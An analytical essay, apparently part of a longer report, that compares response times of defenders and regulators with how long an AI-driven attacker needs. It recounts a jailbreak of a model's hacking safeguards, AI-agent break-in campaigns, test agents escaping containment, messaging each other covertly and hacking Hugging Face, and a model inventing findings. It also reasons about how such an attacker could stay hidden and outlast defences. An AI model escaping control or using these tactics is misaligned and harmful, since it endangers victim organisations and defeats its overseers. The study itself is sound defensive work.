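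Even a US agency that already has the authority to write a rule can take years to do it, because it normally has to publish a proposal, invite comments and answer them before the rule can bind anyone. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 16 rules had taken about four years on average, with a range from one year to almost 14. In 2012 it found an average of more than seven years for 58 workplace safety standards. Both averages cover only rules that agencies finished, so they have the same censoring problem as patching times. Governments respond within days when they have the power to skip this procedure.

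### Orders within days

CISA has this kind of power over the computers of federal civilian agencies. On 13 December 2020, the security company FireEye revealed that attackers had hidden a backdoor in updates to SolarWinds Orion, a program for managing networks. CISA issued an emergency directive that night, giving agencies until noon the next day to disconnect the program. The tampered updates had been going out since March, so learning of the attack took nine months, while the other three steps took less than a day.

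Officials may also know about an attack for months before they issue an order. In September 2025, CISA gave agencies until the end of the following day to check their Cisco firewalls for signs of a spying campaign. Cisco had been helping government agencies investigate that campaign since May. Cisco released patches on the same day as the order, so part of the delay was probably time spent finding and fixing the flaws.

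CISA added the PHP2Shell flaws to its KEV catalogue on Monday 26 October 2026 and gave agencies until Thursday to deal with them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*). That was eight days after the patch. Reports of real victims date from the Wednesday, so an agency that waited until the deadline might have acted a day too late.

The US responded to AI-voiced robocalls by applying a 1991 law. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. On 8 February, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the law, which bans most calls using an artificial or recorded voice unless the recipient has agreed to them. The FCC only had to interpret one word,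 and it had been studying how the law applied to AI since November 2023.

Even so, the ruling came more than two weeks after the primary and had little to do with punishing the person responsible. The FCC fined the political consultant behind the call $6 million under a separate law against falsifying caller ID.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 was even faster, though its legal basis was much less secure. Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards against use in hacking and was available to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how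 to exploit one of them.

The government heard about this and acted within three days of the launch. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. It complied almost immediately because it controlled all access to them. A similar order would not stop an attacker from running a copy of a model on their own machines.

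Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports that the department's order cited both a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies and a regulation meant to keep products away from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Neither had supported an order like this before. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that remote access to software was not an export. A bill that would give the department power over remote access was still before Congress. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order went beyond the government's powers.

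Stretching an old law in this way makes the second step very short, but leaves a court to decide later whether the measure is legal. In this case, the department let some US organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. Fable was available again on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic switched it off.

### From Mythos Preview to a three-day deadline

The US government took longer to respond to the general danger that AI would help attackers find and exploit flaws. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. At the time, CISA usually gave federal agencies three weeks to fix a flaw in the KEV catalogue and rarely gave them less, according to The Record. That spring, SC Media cited a Reuters report that CISA was considering making three days the typical deadline because of advances such as Mythos.

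On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave CISA 30 days to issue directives to speed up the defence of civilian agencies' systems, and gave several departments 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. Developers who took part would let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other partners.

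The order ruled out using the framework to create a licensing requirement. According to Just Security, a compulsory system would have needed either an existing law, which the order didn't cite, or a new one from Congress. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the administration finished the framework in early August but didn't publish it.

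CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 on 10 June, eight days after the executive order. It must have started work well before then, since officials had already discussed the new deadlines with several agencies. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) cites the department's existing legal power to issue such directives, so the executive order added urgency but no new legal authority.

The directive replaces two older ones, including the 2021 directive that set up the KEV catalogue. Agencies now have to consider four factors for each flaw:

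- whether the affected machine is publicly exposed, for example on the internet
- whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue
- whether an attacker can automate every step needed to exploit it
- whether exploiting it gives total or only partial control

CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide to the directive, lists the deadlines for all 16 combinations of these factors. They reduce to a few rules:

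| Factors present | Deadline |
|---|---|
| None, or total control alone | The next major upgrade |
| Public exposure alone, automation alone, or automation with total control | 60 days |
| KEV listing alone, or any other pair | 14 days |
| Any three, or all four | 3 days |

If a flaw with a three-day deadline is in the KEV catalogue and gives an attacker total control, the agency must also check whether somebody has already broken into the machine. A KEV listing and total control on their own set a 14-day deadline, although Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) wrongly says they are enough for the three-day one.

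Agencies can sometimes gain time by taking a machine off the public internet. Suppose a flaw in the catalogue gives attackers partial control and they can automate its use. An agency has three days to fix the flaw on an exposed server, but 14 days once the server is disconnected.

Complying with the directive takes much longer than issuing it did. Agencies had 60 days to update their procedures, and they have 180 days, until 7 December 2026, before the new deadlines apply. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, set the same December date for its providers. It had planned to make its new patching rules compulsory in June 2027. Providers that aren't ready can keep their approval until 7 March 2027 if they follow a plan to correct the problem.

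### Whether three days is achievable

Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV section at CISA, wrote on LinkedIn that he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet a three-day deadline. He also expects such deadlines to become frequent, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. In an article for runZero, the security company where he now works, he and a colleague counted only 31 KEV entries that had carried a three-day deadline before the directive. The law firm Wiley Rein's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic".

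CISA says agencies will have far fewer urgent patches to install. At one large agency it studied, 1 percent of vulnerabilities had to be patched within three days, and 60 percent could wait for the next upgrade. This makes the three-day deadline more plausible, but agencies with more internet-facing systems may have more urgent patches. Agencies also missed more than a third of the longer deadlines under the 2021 directive.

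Sorting the flaws takes work, too. CISA says it publishes three of the four answers for every CVE. Garrity found in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines* that CISA's assessments covered only 45.8 percent of CVEs, which would leave agencies to assess the rest. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells a service that fills this gap. In Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*, Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs asked who, after deep cuts to CISA's staff and budget, would check that agencies assess risk properly.

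Wiley Rein also objects that the directive doesn't cover flaws that attackers exploit before CISA lists them. This is only partly right, because an unlisted flaw still has a three-day deadline if the other three factors are present. The firm objects more convincingly that a deadline for installing a patch can't help when no patch exists. In that case, agencies have to disconnect the machine or find another workaround.

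CISA was already setting three-day deadlines for individual flaws. In June 2026, the software maker Ivanti announced a maximum-severity flaw in its Sentry product on a Tuesday. CISA listed the flaw that Thursday and gave agencies three days to fix it, according to SC Media's *CISA gives agencies 3 days to patch maximum severity Ivanti vulnerability*. An agency that met the deadline would have fixed the flaw within five days of the announcement, far faster than any of the median times for fully fixing a flaw across an organisation.

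### The European Commission and the escaped agents

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' systems. The two companies volunteered documents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report of 14 October.

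*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was still studying the answers. Formal investigations could begin that month, though *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the decision may slip into January. An investigation would open about five months after the first escapes and would only start a process that could end in a fine of up to 3 percent of a company's yearly sales.

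Comparing the Commission with the Commerce Department's three days is somewhat unfair to the Commission. The US order temporarily restricted a product, while the Commission has to establish whether two companies broke the law, and the companies have a right to defend themselves. The AI Act lets the Commission ask for a model's withdrawal, but the agents escaped during testing, so taking a model off the market might not have addressed the cause.

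Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to these incidents, and some argue that its research exemption covers them. The AI Office therefore has to find authority, the second step, while it is still working on the first.

The Commission was fortunate to have any authority. It proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the law came into force in August 2024. The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had escaped. If the agents had escaped in 2025, the Commission would have had to wait a year to use these powers.

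### NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act

Two other EU laws took a similar time. NIS2 requires organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health to manage their security risks and report serious incidents. It is a directive, so each member state has to pass its own law to put it into practice. The EU adopted it in December 2022 and gave governments until October 2024 to do this. In November 2024, the Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 member states for missing the deadline. Germany's law took effect in December 2025, almost five years after the Commission proposed the directive.

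The Cyber Resilience Act applies directly in every member state, so it avoids that delay. It requires makers of hardware and software to build security into their products and supply updates. Its main obligations apply only from 11 December 2027, three years after it came into force, because makers need time to redesign their products. Even then, most products already on the market can stay in use unchanged, so a supermarket could keep running a refrigeration controller from 2020 until the hardware fails.

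Long lags like these matter less if the danger also lasts for years. Insecure products have been a problem for decades, so a law that improves them in 2027 will still be useful, though it can't stop a campaign that is already under way.

### Reporting deadlines

Governments can shorten the first step by making victims and software makers report what they know.

| Rule | When the clock starts | First reports due |
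|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | The organisation learns of a breach of personal data | 72 hours |
| NIS2 | The organisation learns of a serious incident | 24 hours, with more detail by 72 hours |
| Cyber Resilience Act, from September 2026 | The maker learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product | 24 hours, with more detail by 72 hours |
| US stock market rule, from December 2023 | The company decides that the incident is material, meaning important to investors | Four business days |
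| CIRCIA, once the rule applies | The organisation reasonably believes that a serious incident has happened | 72 hours, or 24 hours after paying a ransom |

Each of these reporting deadlines starts some time after the attacker breaks in. At Mandiant's 2025 median dwell time of 14 days, a victim with 72 hours to report would tell the government on day 17, and one with 24 hours would do so on day 15. At the espionage median of 122 days, the reports would come on days 125 and 123. Detecting intruders earlier would therefore speed up this first step far more than a stricter deadline would.

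The US stock market rule allows a further delay because its deadline of four business days starts only when the company decides that an incident is material. A company that takes a week to decide, and then uses all four days, will report 11 to 13 days after discovering the incident. The rule forbids unreasonable delay in deciding, but what is reasonable depends on the case.

Companies don't always meet these deadlines. Booking.com learned of a theft of customer data on 13 January 2019 and told the Dutch data protection authority on 7 February, 22 days late. The authority fined it 475,000 euros. Ireland's regulator fined Twitter 450,000 euros for reporting a breach late, on 8 January 2019, when it should have known about the breach by 3 January. Fines don't measure how often reports are late, because regulators penalise only a few of the failures they find and never hear of some others.

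Some companies have reported incidents before they had to. In May 2024, an official at the US Securities and Exchange Commission asked companies to stop using the section for material incidents before they had decided that an incident was material. Investors could mistake these early reports for news of serious damage.

A first report can also be incomplete, as Binance's was after the October theft. NIS2 allows for this by requiring little information within the first 24 hours and more later. In November 2025, the Commission proposed extending the GDPR reporting deadline from 72 to 96 hours, which would give organisations more time to investigate.

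The escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic showed the limits of relying on AI companies to disclose incidents voluntarily. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a research organisation, called such reports insufficient and asked for mandatory incident reports, with the power to investigate serious cases. If mandatory reports had given the AI Office the information it wanted in July, the office could have spent the autumn deciding how to respond.

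### Whether slow rules are better

A slow procedure gives people time to point out mistakes. When the European Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act, open-source developers feared that it would make them liable for code they gave away for free. The final version exempts most non-commercial projects and sets lighter duties for the foundations that support them. An emergency order issued in three days could easily have driven some of those developers away. Companies told CISA that its proposed CIRCIA rule covered too many organisations and incidents, and CISA postponed the rule, partly, it said, to consider such comments.

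The order against Fable and Mythos shows what can go wrong without this time. Anthropic later tested the technique from Amazon's report on other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration. If these results are right, the order did almost nothing to limit attackers. But it cut off partners who were using Mythos to find and fix flaws, some for two weeks and others for longer.

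Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and officials had to decide before anyone had run those tests. The pause also led to a new filter, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and a fresh evaluation of the risks, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited when withdrawing the controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The filter also blocks more harmless requests. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* describes user complaints that the model now refused basic biology questions and restricted more coding tasks.

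Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* carried the harsher criticism that the government had created an "arbitrary, post-hoc system" and was using it against a company it was already feuding with. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted the process set out in law, with clear technical standards. Passing such a law would take time, but officials could then act as quickly as the Commerce Department did, with less doubt about their powers. They could also agree in advance which tests to run before restricting a model.

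The order's speed did make it easier to undo. The department reversed it in 18 days, whereas correcting a mistake in the Cyber Resilience Act could require another proposal and years of negotiation. A quick measure is therefore easier to justify if it expires or must be reviewed soon, and if the harm it might do in the meantime is much smaller than the harm of waiting.

TSA's experience with pipelines fits this approach. In July 2021 it issued a second directive, which prescribed detailed security measures. Operators complained that some of these didn't suit their equipment. A year later, TSA rewrote the directive to set the required results and let each company choose how to achieve them. During that year, the pipelines had an imperfect rule instead of none. TSA proposed a permanent version in November 2024, three and a half years after the attack.

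## Which response times an AI attacker would have to beat

Which responses matter depends on how long the attacker needs its methods to work. An attacker who needs only an afternoon can ignore most patches, as well as rules like TSA's permanent rule for pipelines, which was still a proposal three and a half years after the Colonial Pipeline attack. Several attacks in 2025 and 2026, in which AI did most of the work, give an idea of how long an AI attacker needs.

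### PaperCut, 31 August 2026

PaperCut makes software that schools, universities and companies use to manage printers. In late August 2026, attackers were combining two flaws in the software to run commands on servers without logging in. The times below come from PaperCut's *URGENT Security Advisory* (2026), the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *PaperCut security advisory (AV26-858)* (2026), GreyNoise's *Agents Gone Wild* and SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents* (2026).

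| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 August | PaperCut warns customers that attackers are exploiting its software |
| 27 August, 16:10 | First emergency patch |
| 28 August, 10:42 | Second emergency patch |
| 31 August | CISA lists both flaws as exploited; a new attacker starts work with AI agents |
| Just under 4 hours after that start | The agents break into their first real victim |
| About 2 hours later | They first gain administrator rights over a victim's whole network |
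| 1 September, 08:22 | Third emergency patch |
| 9 September | GreyNoise describes the campaign in public |
| 10 September, 04:00 | Fully tested patch |

News reports disagree about whether a patch existed when the AI-run campaign began. Ahmed's *Hackers Use Hundreds of AI Agents to Exploit PaperCut Zero-Days* (2026) implies that none did, while SC Media dates the emergency patches to 27 August. The flaws were zero-days because other attackers had used them before PaperCut could fix them. But by 31 August, an emergency patch had been available to customers for more than three days. The September release, covered in The Hacker News' *PaperCut Replaces Emergency Patches With Fixes for Two Actively Exploited Flaws* (2026), only replaced the emergency patches with a fully tested version.

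The patches may even have helped this attacker. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* draws on files that the attacker left on an open web server. The earliest files, from 31 August, show a comparison of patched and unpatched versions of the software.

An organisation that installed the second patch over the weekend had a good chance of escaping the attack. The first patch hadn't fully fixed the flaws, according to Greig's *PaperCut warns of hackers using printer management software flaw in attacks* (2026), and PaperCut later urged customers who had only the first or second patch to upgrade immediately. Outsiders would have had trouble counting the organisations that patched quickly, because the emergency patches didn't change the software's version number.

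Once the campaign was running, the agents broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds, too quickly for anyone at the eleventh to act on a warning from the first. GreyNoise eventually counted 440 compromised servers at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries, and 204 of those organisations were in education.

Automatic blocking could have stopped some of these attacks. GreyNoise had been tracking the attacker's internet address since early July, when the attacker was using it to probe other companies' products. The Hacker News' *PaperCut Attacker Uses Hundreds of AI Agents to Compromise 440+ Instances* (2026) reports that the security company Arctic Wolf also linked the address to attacks on PaperCut about a week before GreyNoise's report. A firewall already set to refuse traffic from that address would have blocked attacks from it however fast they came, though the attacker could easily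 have switched to another address.

The agents got into far more organisations than they took control of. The figures below are from Markovic's *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (2026).

| Outcome | Victims | Share of the 395 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents broke into a server | 395 | 100% |
| They also stole login details | 280 | 71% |
| They stole secrets of the operating system or network | 147 | 37% |
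| They gained administrator rights over the whole network | 12 | 3% |

The agents took between 5 and 144 minutes to gain full control in the 12 cases where they succeeded. Defenders were only partly responsible for the other 383 cases stopping short of full control. PaperCut reports that security software stopped some intruders and cut the affected machine off from the network. But SC Media also describes cases where the attacker did nothing for several days between breaking in and taking full control. A more attentive attacker would have given those victims less time to respond.

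The campaign is also relevant to the first step of the frozen-model argument, that a model's methods are the ones it had when training ended. The agents ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The flaws had been public for four days, so they almost certainly weren't in its training data, but the model still helped produce a working exploit in an afternoon. Blackpoint points out that the techniques were familiar, and the model also had a patch to study.

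The agents also kept notes, which let a later session continue where an earlier one had stopped. The second day's notes listed 291 failed attempts by cause, so that the next round could deal with each cause separately. A human operator stepped in a few times, but GreyNoise told SC Media that the agents did the "overwhelming majority" of tasks on their own. Nothing suggests that the model's weights changed. A frozen model with good notes can therefore adapt within a day, at least to obstacles that it can observe and already knows how to overcome.

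### The espionage campaign of 2025

An earlier campaign depended on a model that its maker could switch off. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that in mid-September 2025 the company detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations. Anthropic believes the group worked for the Chinese state. Investigators spent the next ten days working out the extent of the campaign and banned accounts as they found them. The group had targeted about 30 organisations and got into a handful.

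Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so the attackers' dwell time is unknown. The investigation lasted ten days, and some accounts may have stayed active for part of that time.

Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work, at times making several requests a second. Individual stages still took much longer than the PaperCut break-ins. In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding a flaw, exploiting it and exploring the victim's network, and a human spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the attackers had to check its results. These mistakes may have slowed the campaign more than the defenders did.

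The bans worked because every instruction to Claude passed through Anthropic's systems, which wouldn't be true of a model with public weights, such as DeepSeek's. Banning an account also doesn't remove a backdoor from a victim's network, and Anthropic found evidence that the group had already handed its access to other teams.

Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest* (2026) reports that independent researchers disputed Anthropic's account because the company published no technical traces for others to check. The digest also describes a later case with better evidence, in which a single operator with a similar AI set-up broke into nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. Those seven weeks are several times Mandiant's median dwell time of 14 days, but they cover all nine agencies, and the attacker may have finished with some within days.

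### The agents that escaped from tests

The escapes that led to the European Commission's inquiries became public in July 2026. ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) reported Anthropic's disclosure on 31 July, shortly after OpenAI's. OpenAI's case is easier to time because the company published a detailed chronology in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and an accompanying technical report.

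OpenAI was training and testing unreleased models, and many of the agents were supposed to work separately, without access to the internet.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a message for other agents on an internal server |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet; around this time, one OpenAI team notices |
| 27 June | A security alert leads to the agents; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
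| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes the server offline and revokes the agents' login details |
| 7 July | Security tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents find new ways to exchange messages and reach the internet |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19 July | Another alert; OpenAI starts stopping the tests |
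| 20 July | OpenAI links the agents to the break-in, informs Hugging Face and takes its first containment measures |

OpenAI took 11 days to detect the second escape, counting from 8 July, and one more to begin containing it. Containment began 55 days after agents first reached the internet on 26 May. Hugging Face, which didn't control the agents and had no reason to expect them, disclosed the break-in no more than five days after it began.

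The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) says OpenAI's staff didn't notice for weeks. But OpenAI's chronology shows that one team saw messages and unauthorised internet access in late May, though the leaders of the July response didn't know how significant this was. In terms of the response chain, the company had detected the problem but not understood it. Its countermeasures in early July closed the routes it knew about, but the agents found others about a day after tests resumed.

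This is some evidence that a model can quickly replace a blocked method. It is weaker evidence that a model could do this without practice, because the main model had been in training while the first message board and internet route existed, and OpenAI found that training had rewarded some of the behaviour behind the escape. During the July tests, the message board also gave the agents a shared memory, so one agent's discovery could help the rest.

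These response times could have been shorter or longer in other settings. OpenAI had deliberately left out safeguards that it uses in its public products, and it says those safeguards would have detected the incident. But the agents were trying to solve a test, and they were noticed because their heavy use of the server caused an outage, which an attacker trying to stay hidden would have had good reason to avoid. OpenAI could also stop the agents quickly once it understood the problem, because they were running on its own computers.

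### How many systems are still unpatched

The PaperCut campaign began about four days after the first patch. A simple calculation shows how few systems organisations would normally have fixed by then. If patching has a fixed half-life of h days, the share still open after t days is

S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

Verizon's median of 43 days and Moody's median of 87 days can serve as two possible half-lives.

| Time since the patch | Still open, 43-day half-life | Still open, 87-day half-life |
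|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| 4 days | 94% | 97% |
| 30 days | 62% | 79% |
| 90 days | 23% | 49% |
| 1 year | 0.3% | 5% |

For an attack that takes hours, the assumed half-life makes almost no difference. Even if organisations patched half of their remaining systems every day, 89 percent would still be open after four hours, though only 6 percent would be after four days. Much faster patching would therefore have protected most PaperCut customers from a campaign that began on 31 August, but few from one that began within hours of the patch.

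The calculation assumes constant decay, so a system still unpatched on day 300 is as likely to be patched the next day as one still unpatched on day 3. Real patching slows over time, and Qualys found 9 percent of KEV cases still open after about a year, more than either column predicts. Verizon's 43-day figure also apparently leaves out unfinished cases, which makes it too short for a true half-life.

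In a well-publicised emergency, however, a 43-day half-life underestimates how fast defenders respond. By 10 September, two weeks after the first emergency patch, PaperCut said that most customers had either patched their servers or put them behind a firewall. With a 43-day half-life, only 20 percent would have done so. PaperCut gave no exact figure and had an interest in reassuring people, but the difference is large. The French supermarkets reacted even faster. The number of reachable refrigeration panels fell from 1,781 to 537 in two days, a half-life of about 28 hours.

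A single half-life also can't describe how quickly systems get patched when the software's maker can install the patch itself on only some of them. After researchers found a severe flaw in WordPress, a program that runs many websites, its developers turned on forced automatic updates, according to TrustedSec's *AI Offense is Not Noclip Mode*. Most of the sites that accept such updates could have the patch soon after release, while sites that can't receive them might stay vulnerable for years.

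An attacker can also use several exploits. Suppose it has one for each of five programs that an organisation runs, and all five get patches on the same day. If the organisation patches each program independently with a 43-day half-life, the chance that at least one exploit still works after 90 days is

1 − (1 − 0.23)⁵ = about 74 percent

With an 87-day half-life, it is 96 percent. Patching isn't really independent, because an organisation that is slow with one program is probably slow with the others, so careful organisations would do better than these figures suggest and careless ones worse. Still, a frozen attacker with a varied stock of exploits could lose most of them and keep a way in.

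### Hours, weeks and years

The table compares attackers by how long they need their methods to work, which can be much shorter than the whole campaign.

| The attacker needs its methods for | Responses it has to beat | Examples of measured times |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | Automatic blocking and live detection | About a minute for a change to spread through Cloudflare's network |
| Weeks | Containment, public warnings and the first patches | 5 days (median) to a CISA listing; 9 days for victims who find the intruder themselves |
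| Months | Most patches, emergency orders and discovery of quiet intruders | 43 and 87 days for patches; 122 days for spies |
| Years | All of these, repeatedly, as well as new laws | 4 to 5 years for the EU's Cyber Resilience Act |

Against an attack that lasts hours, defenders have to rely almost entirely on what they set up beforehand, though staff can still disconnect a machine if they are awake and have permission. Published commands from one PaperCut intrusion show that the attacker installed remote-access software about 21 minutes after the first command. An alert that nobody reads until the next working day would come too late to stop that, whether or not the attacker uses AI.

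An attacker that needs weeks has to deal with other people's discoveries as well as its own victims'. Spies stayed unnoticed for a median of 122 days in Mandiant's 2025 cases. If discovery is equally likely on each day, and an attacker has broken into ten organisations in separate ways, half the time the first discovery will come within

122 / 10 = about 12 days

With a hundred victims, the first detection will come within about 30 hours. The real times are probably longer, since Mandiant can't count undiscovered intruders. But an attacker that needs many victims at once can expect somebody to notice much sooner than a typical victim would.

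One discovery can expose every copy of a frozen model, but only if the victim understands the attack and others act on the warning. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in May but didn't draw the right conclusion, and the French alert didn't prevent the second wave of attacks on supermarkets.

Over months, the attacker could also lose access through unrelated events, such as a company replacing an old server or changing its passwords after a different incident. Over years, governments can change which products companies sell and who may run powerful AI models. A method that works in any one week could still fail at some point over two years, so a single average response time is a poor guide to the attacker's chances.

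### How quickly the attacker can change

The attacker has response times too, and AI has shortened some of them.

| What changes | Time needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The text in the model's context, or its notes | Minutes to about a day | PaperCut agents sorted their failures by cause on the second day |
| A tool | Hours | The first PaperCut victim came less than 4 hours after work began |
| The model itself | Months | Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and Mythos 5 in June |

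The first two kinds of change don't require new weights, so a frozen model can make them, and both are faster than any typical patching time. But they have limits. The model can note that an exploit failed and what error the server returned, but it can't note why a hidden monitoring system raised an alarm.

The third kind matters for human attackers, who can replace a frozen model with a better one during a campaign. They may have to wait for open-weight models, which anyone can download, because the strongest models often come with safeguards or restricted access. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier in cyber capability by four to seven months, according to a Moody's report that Poireault summarises. The previous estimate was six to ten months.

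If that gap applied to Claude Mythos Preview, open models with similar hacking ability would have appeared between August and November 2026. CISA's new patching deadlines, part of the US response to such models, apply from 7 December. This comparison is rough because the institute estimated a general gap, which may not hold for a particular ability. But it suggests the government's eight-month response took at least as long as open models needed to catch up.

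Restricting access to a new model gives defenders a head start that lasts as long as the restriction. If the share of unpatched systems halves every 87 days, between 18 and 38 percent would still lack a patch four to seven months after its release. If it halves every 43 days, 3 to 14 percent would. These figures assume that the patch exists on the first day of the head start. By November, maintainers had patched only 12 percent of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them, so producing patches took up much of the head start.

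An AI acting without a human operator would find this kind of upgrade harder. It could download a newer model, but that model might not share its goals. It could also try to retrain itself, as an agent did in Irregular's experiments, but then it would no longer be frozen.

### Reasons to expect a better defence

Average response times cover both a school's neglected print server and the best-protected systems in the country. An attacker who wants to shut down a particular power grid or steal a particular company's model has to beat the people who defend it, who may patch within hours and watch their network all night. The PaperCut victims were mostly organisations that had left a vulnerable server open to the internet, so we can infer little about well-defended targets from the number of victims.

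But well-defended organisations still depend on others. OpenAI has skilled staff and direct control of its systems, yet agents got around its restrictions through another company's software and then attacked a third company. High-value targets respond faster than the averages suggest, but some steps can still be slow.

Defenders can also use AI. Anthropic's investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the espionage campaign, and OpenAI is using more computing power to monitor its agents' reasoning. AI should speed up detection and understanding most, since both involve reading large amounts of data. It will speed up patch installation less. If AI cuts the time to write a patch from a week to an hour, but installation still takes 43 days, the total time falls by about 14 percent.

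The data may also understate how quickly people would react to a catastrophe. Most past attacks threatened a small number of organisations, so everyone else could reasonably leave patching until the next month. An attack that visibly threatened everybody would give people a much stronger reason to act and governments a reason to use emergency powers. The French shop owners and the organisations that took websites offline because of PHP2Shell reacted within days to much smaller threats.

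That kind of response requires people to see the danger while they can still stop it, and an attacker that expects a strong reaction has a reason to stay hidden until its last step. People also have to know what to disconnect. A shop can manage its fridges without remote access for a week, but a city that disconnects its electricity supply causes some of the harm it wants to prevent. The attack might also interrupt the networks that defenders use to send warnings and patches.

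The slow averages are therefore better evidence that an AI could break into many places than that it could keep control of them. The PaperCut agents, for example, rarely gained full control of the organisations they entered. GreyNoise couldn't tell whether the attacker planned to use its access or pass it to someone else. PaperCut told customers who suspected a break-in to wipe the server and restore a clean backup, which would remove an intruder that had not spread beyond that server.

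Even if all 395 intrusions had been as hard to find as a typical spy's and had been discovered at a constant rate, only about 50 would have lasted a year. Far fewer would actually last that long, because GreyNoise's public report gave the remaining victims a reason to look. This would not matter to an attacker that needs only the first few hours of access. An attacker that needs to hold many systems for months would have to keep breaking in, and each new attempt would give defenders another chance to learn.

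The record of AI attacks is still too short to rule out more capable attackers. Moody's noted in October that nobody had publicly documented a criminal or state campaign comparable to OpenAI's escape, and attributed this partly to high computing costs and restricted access to the best models. It expects both barriers to be temporary. The PaperCut campaign reached far more organisations than OpenAI's agents did, but penetrated most of them much less deeply. An attacker that reached as many organisations as the PaperCut campaign and was as persistent as OpenAI's agents would be harder to stop than either.

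### A comparison with disease outbreaks

Public health's 7-1-7 target resembles the response chain. Under this target, countries should detect a suspected outbreak within 7 days of its emergence, notify public health authorities within 1 day of detection, and complete the first response measures within 7 more days. These measures include confirming the cause in a laboratory and starting to control the spread. The total is at most 15 days. The target is a goal and doesn't measure how often countries meet it.

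OpenAI's July incident can be measured against the same three steps.

| Step | 7-1-7 target | OpenAI, from 8 July |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 7 days | 11 days |
| Notification | 1 day | 1 day, to Hugging Face |
| First response | 7 days | Initial containment on the day of notification |

By this count, OpenAI missed only the detection target, although detection took 54 days if measured from 26 May. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, victims who found an intruder themselves took about 9 days, which would also miss the target by a little. By public health standards, then, computer defenders are not unusually slow to notice an attack.

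The later steps differ. Cloudflare can change its whole network in a minute, but no one can vaccinate a population remotely, and a vaccine may not exist even when the first response measures are complete. Outbreaks also have a speed limit that computer attacks lack, because a pathogen needs time to incubate and pass from person to person, however quickly an AI might have helped to design it. That time gives doctors days or weeks to respond, but incubation can also delay detection, since infected people may spread the disease before they feel ill.

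The patching times therefore apply to an AI attacker only while its plan depends on computers. If it planned to steal laboratory data and then help someone release a pathogen, patches and passwords might stop the theft. After a release, its success would depend on how quickly doctors recognised the disease and health authorities controlled it, which can't be estimated from patching times.
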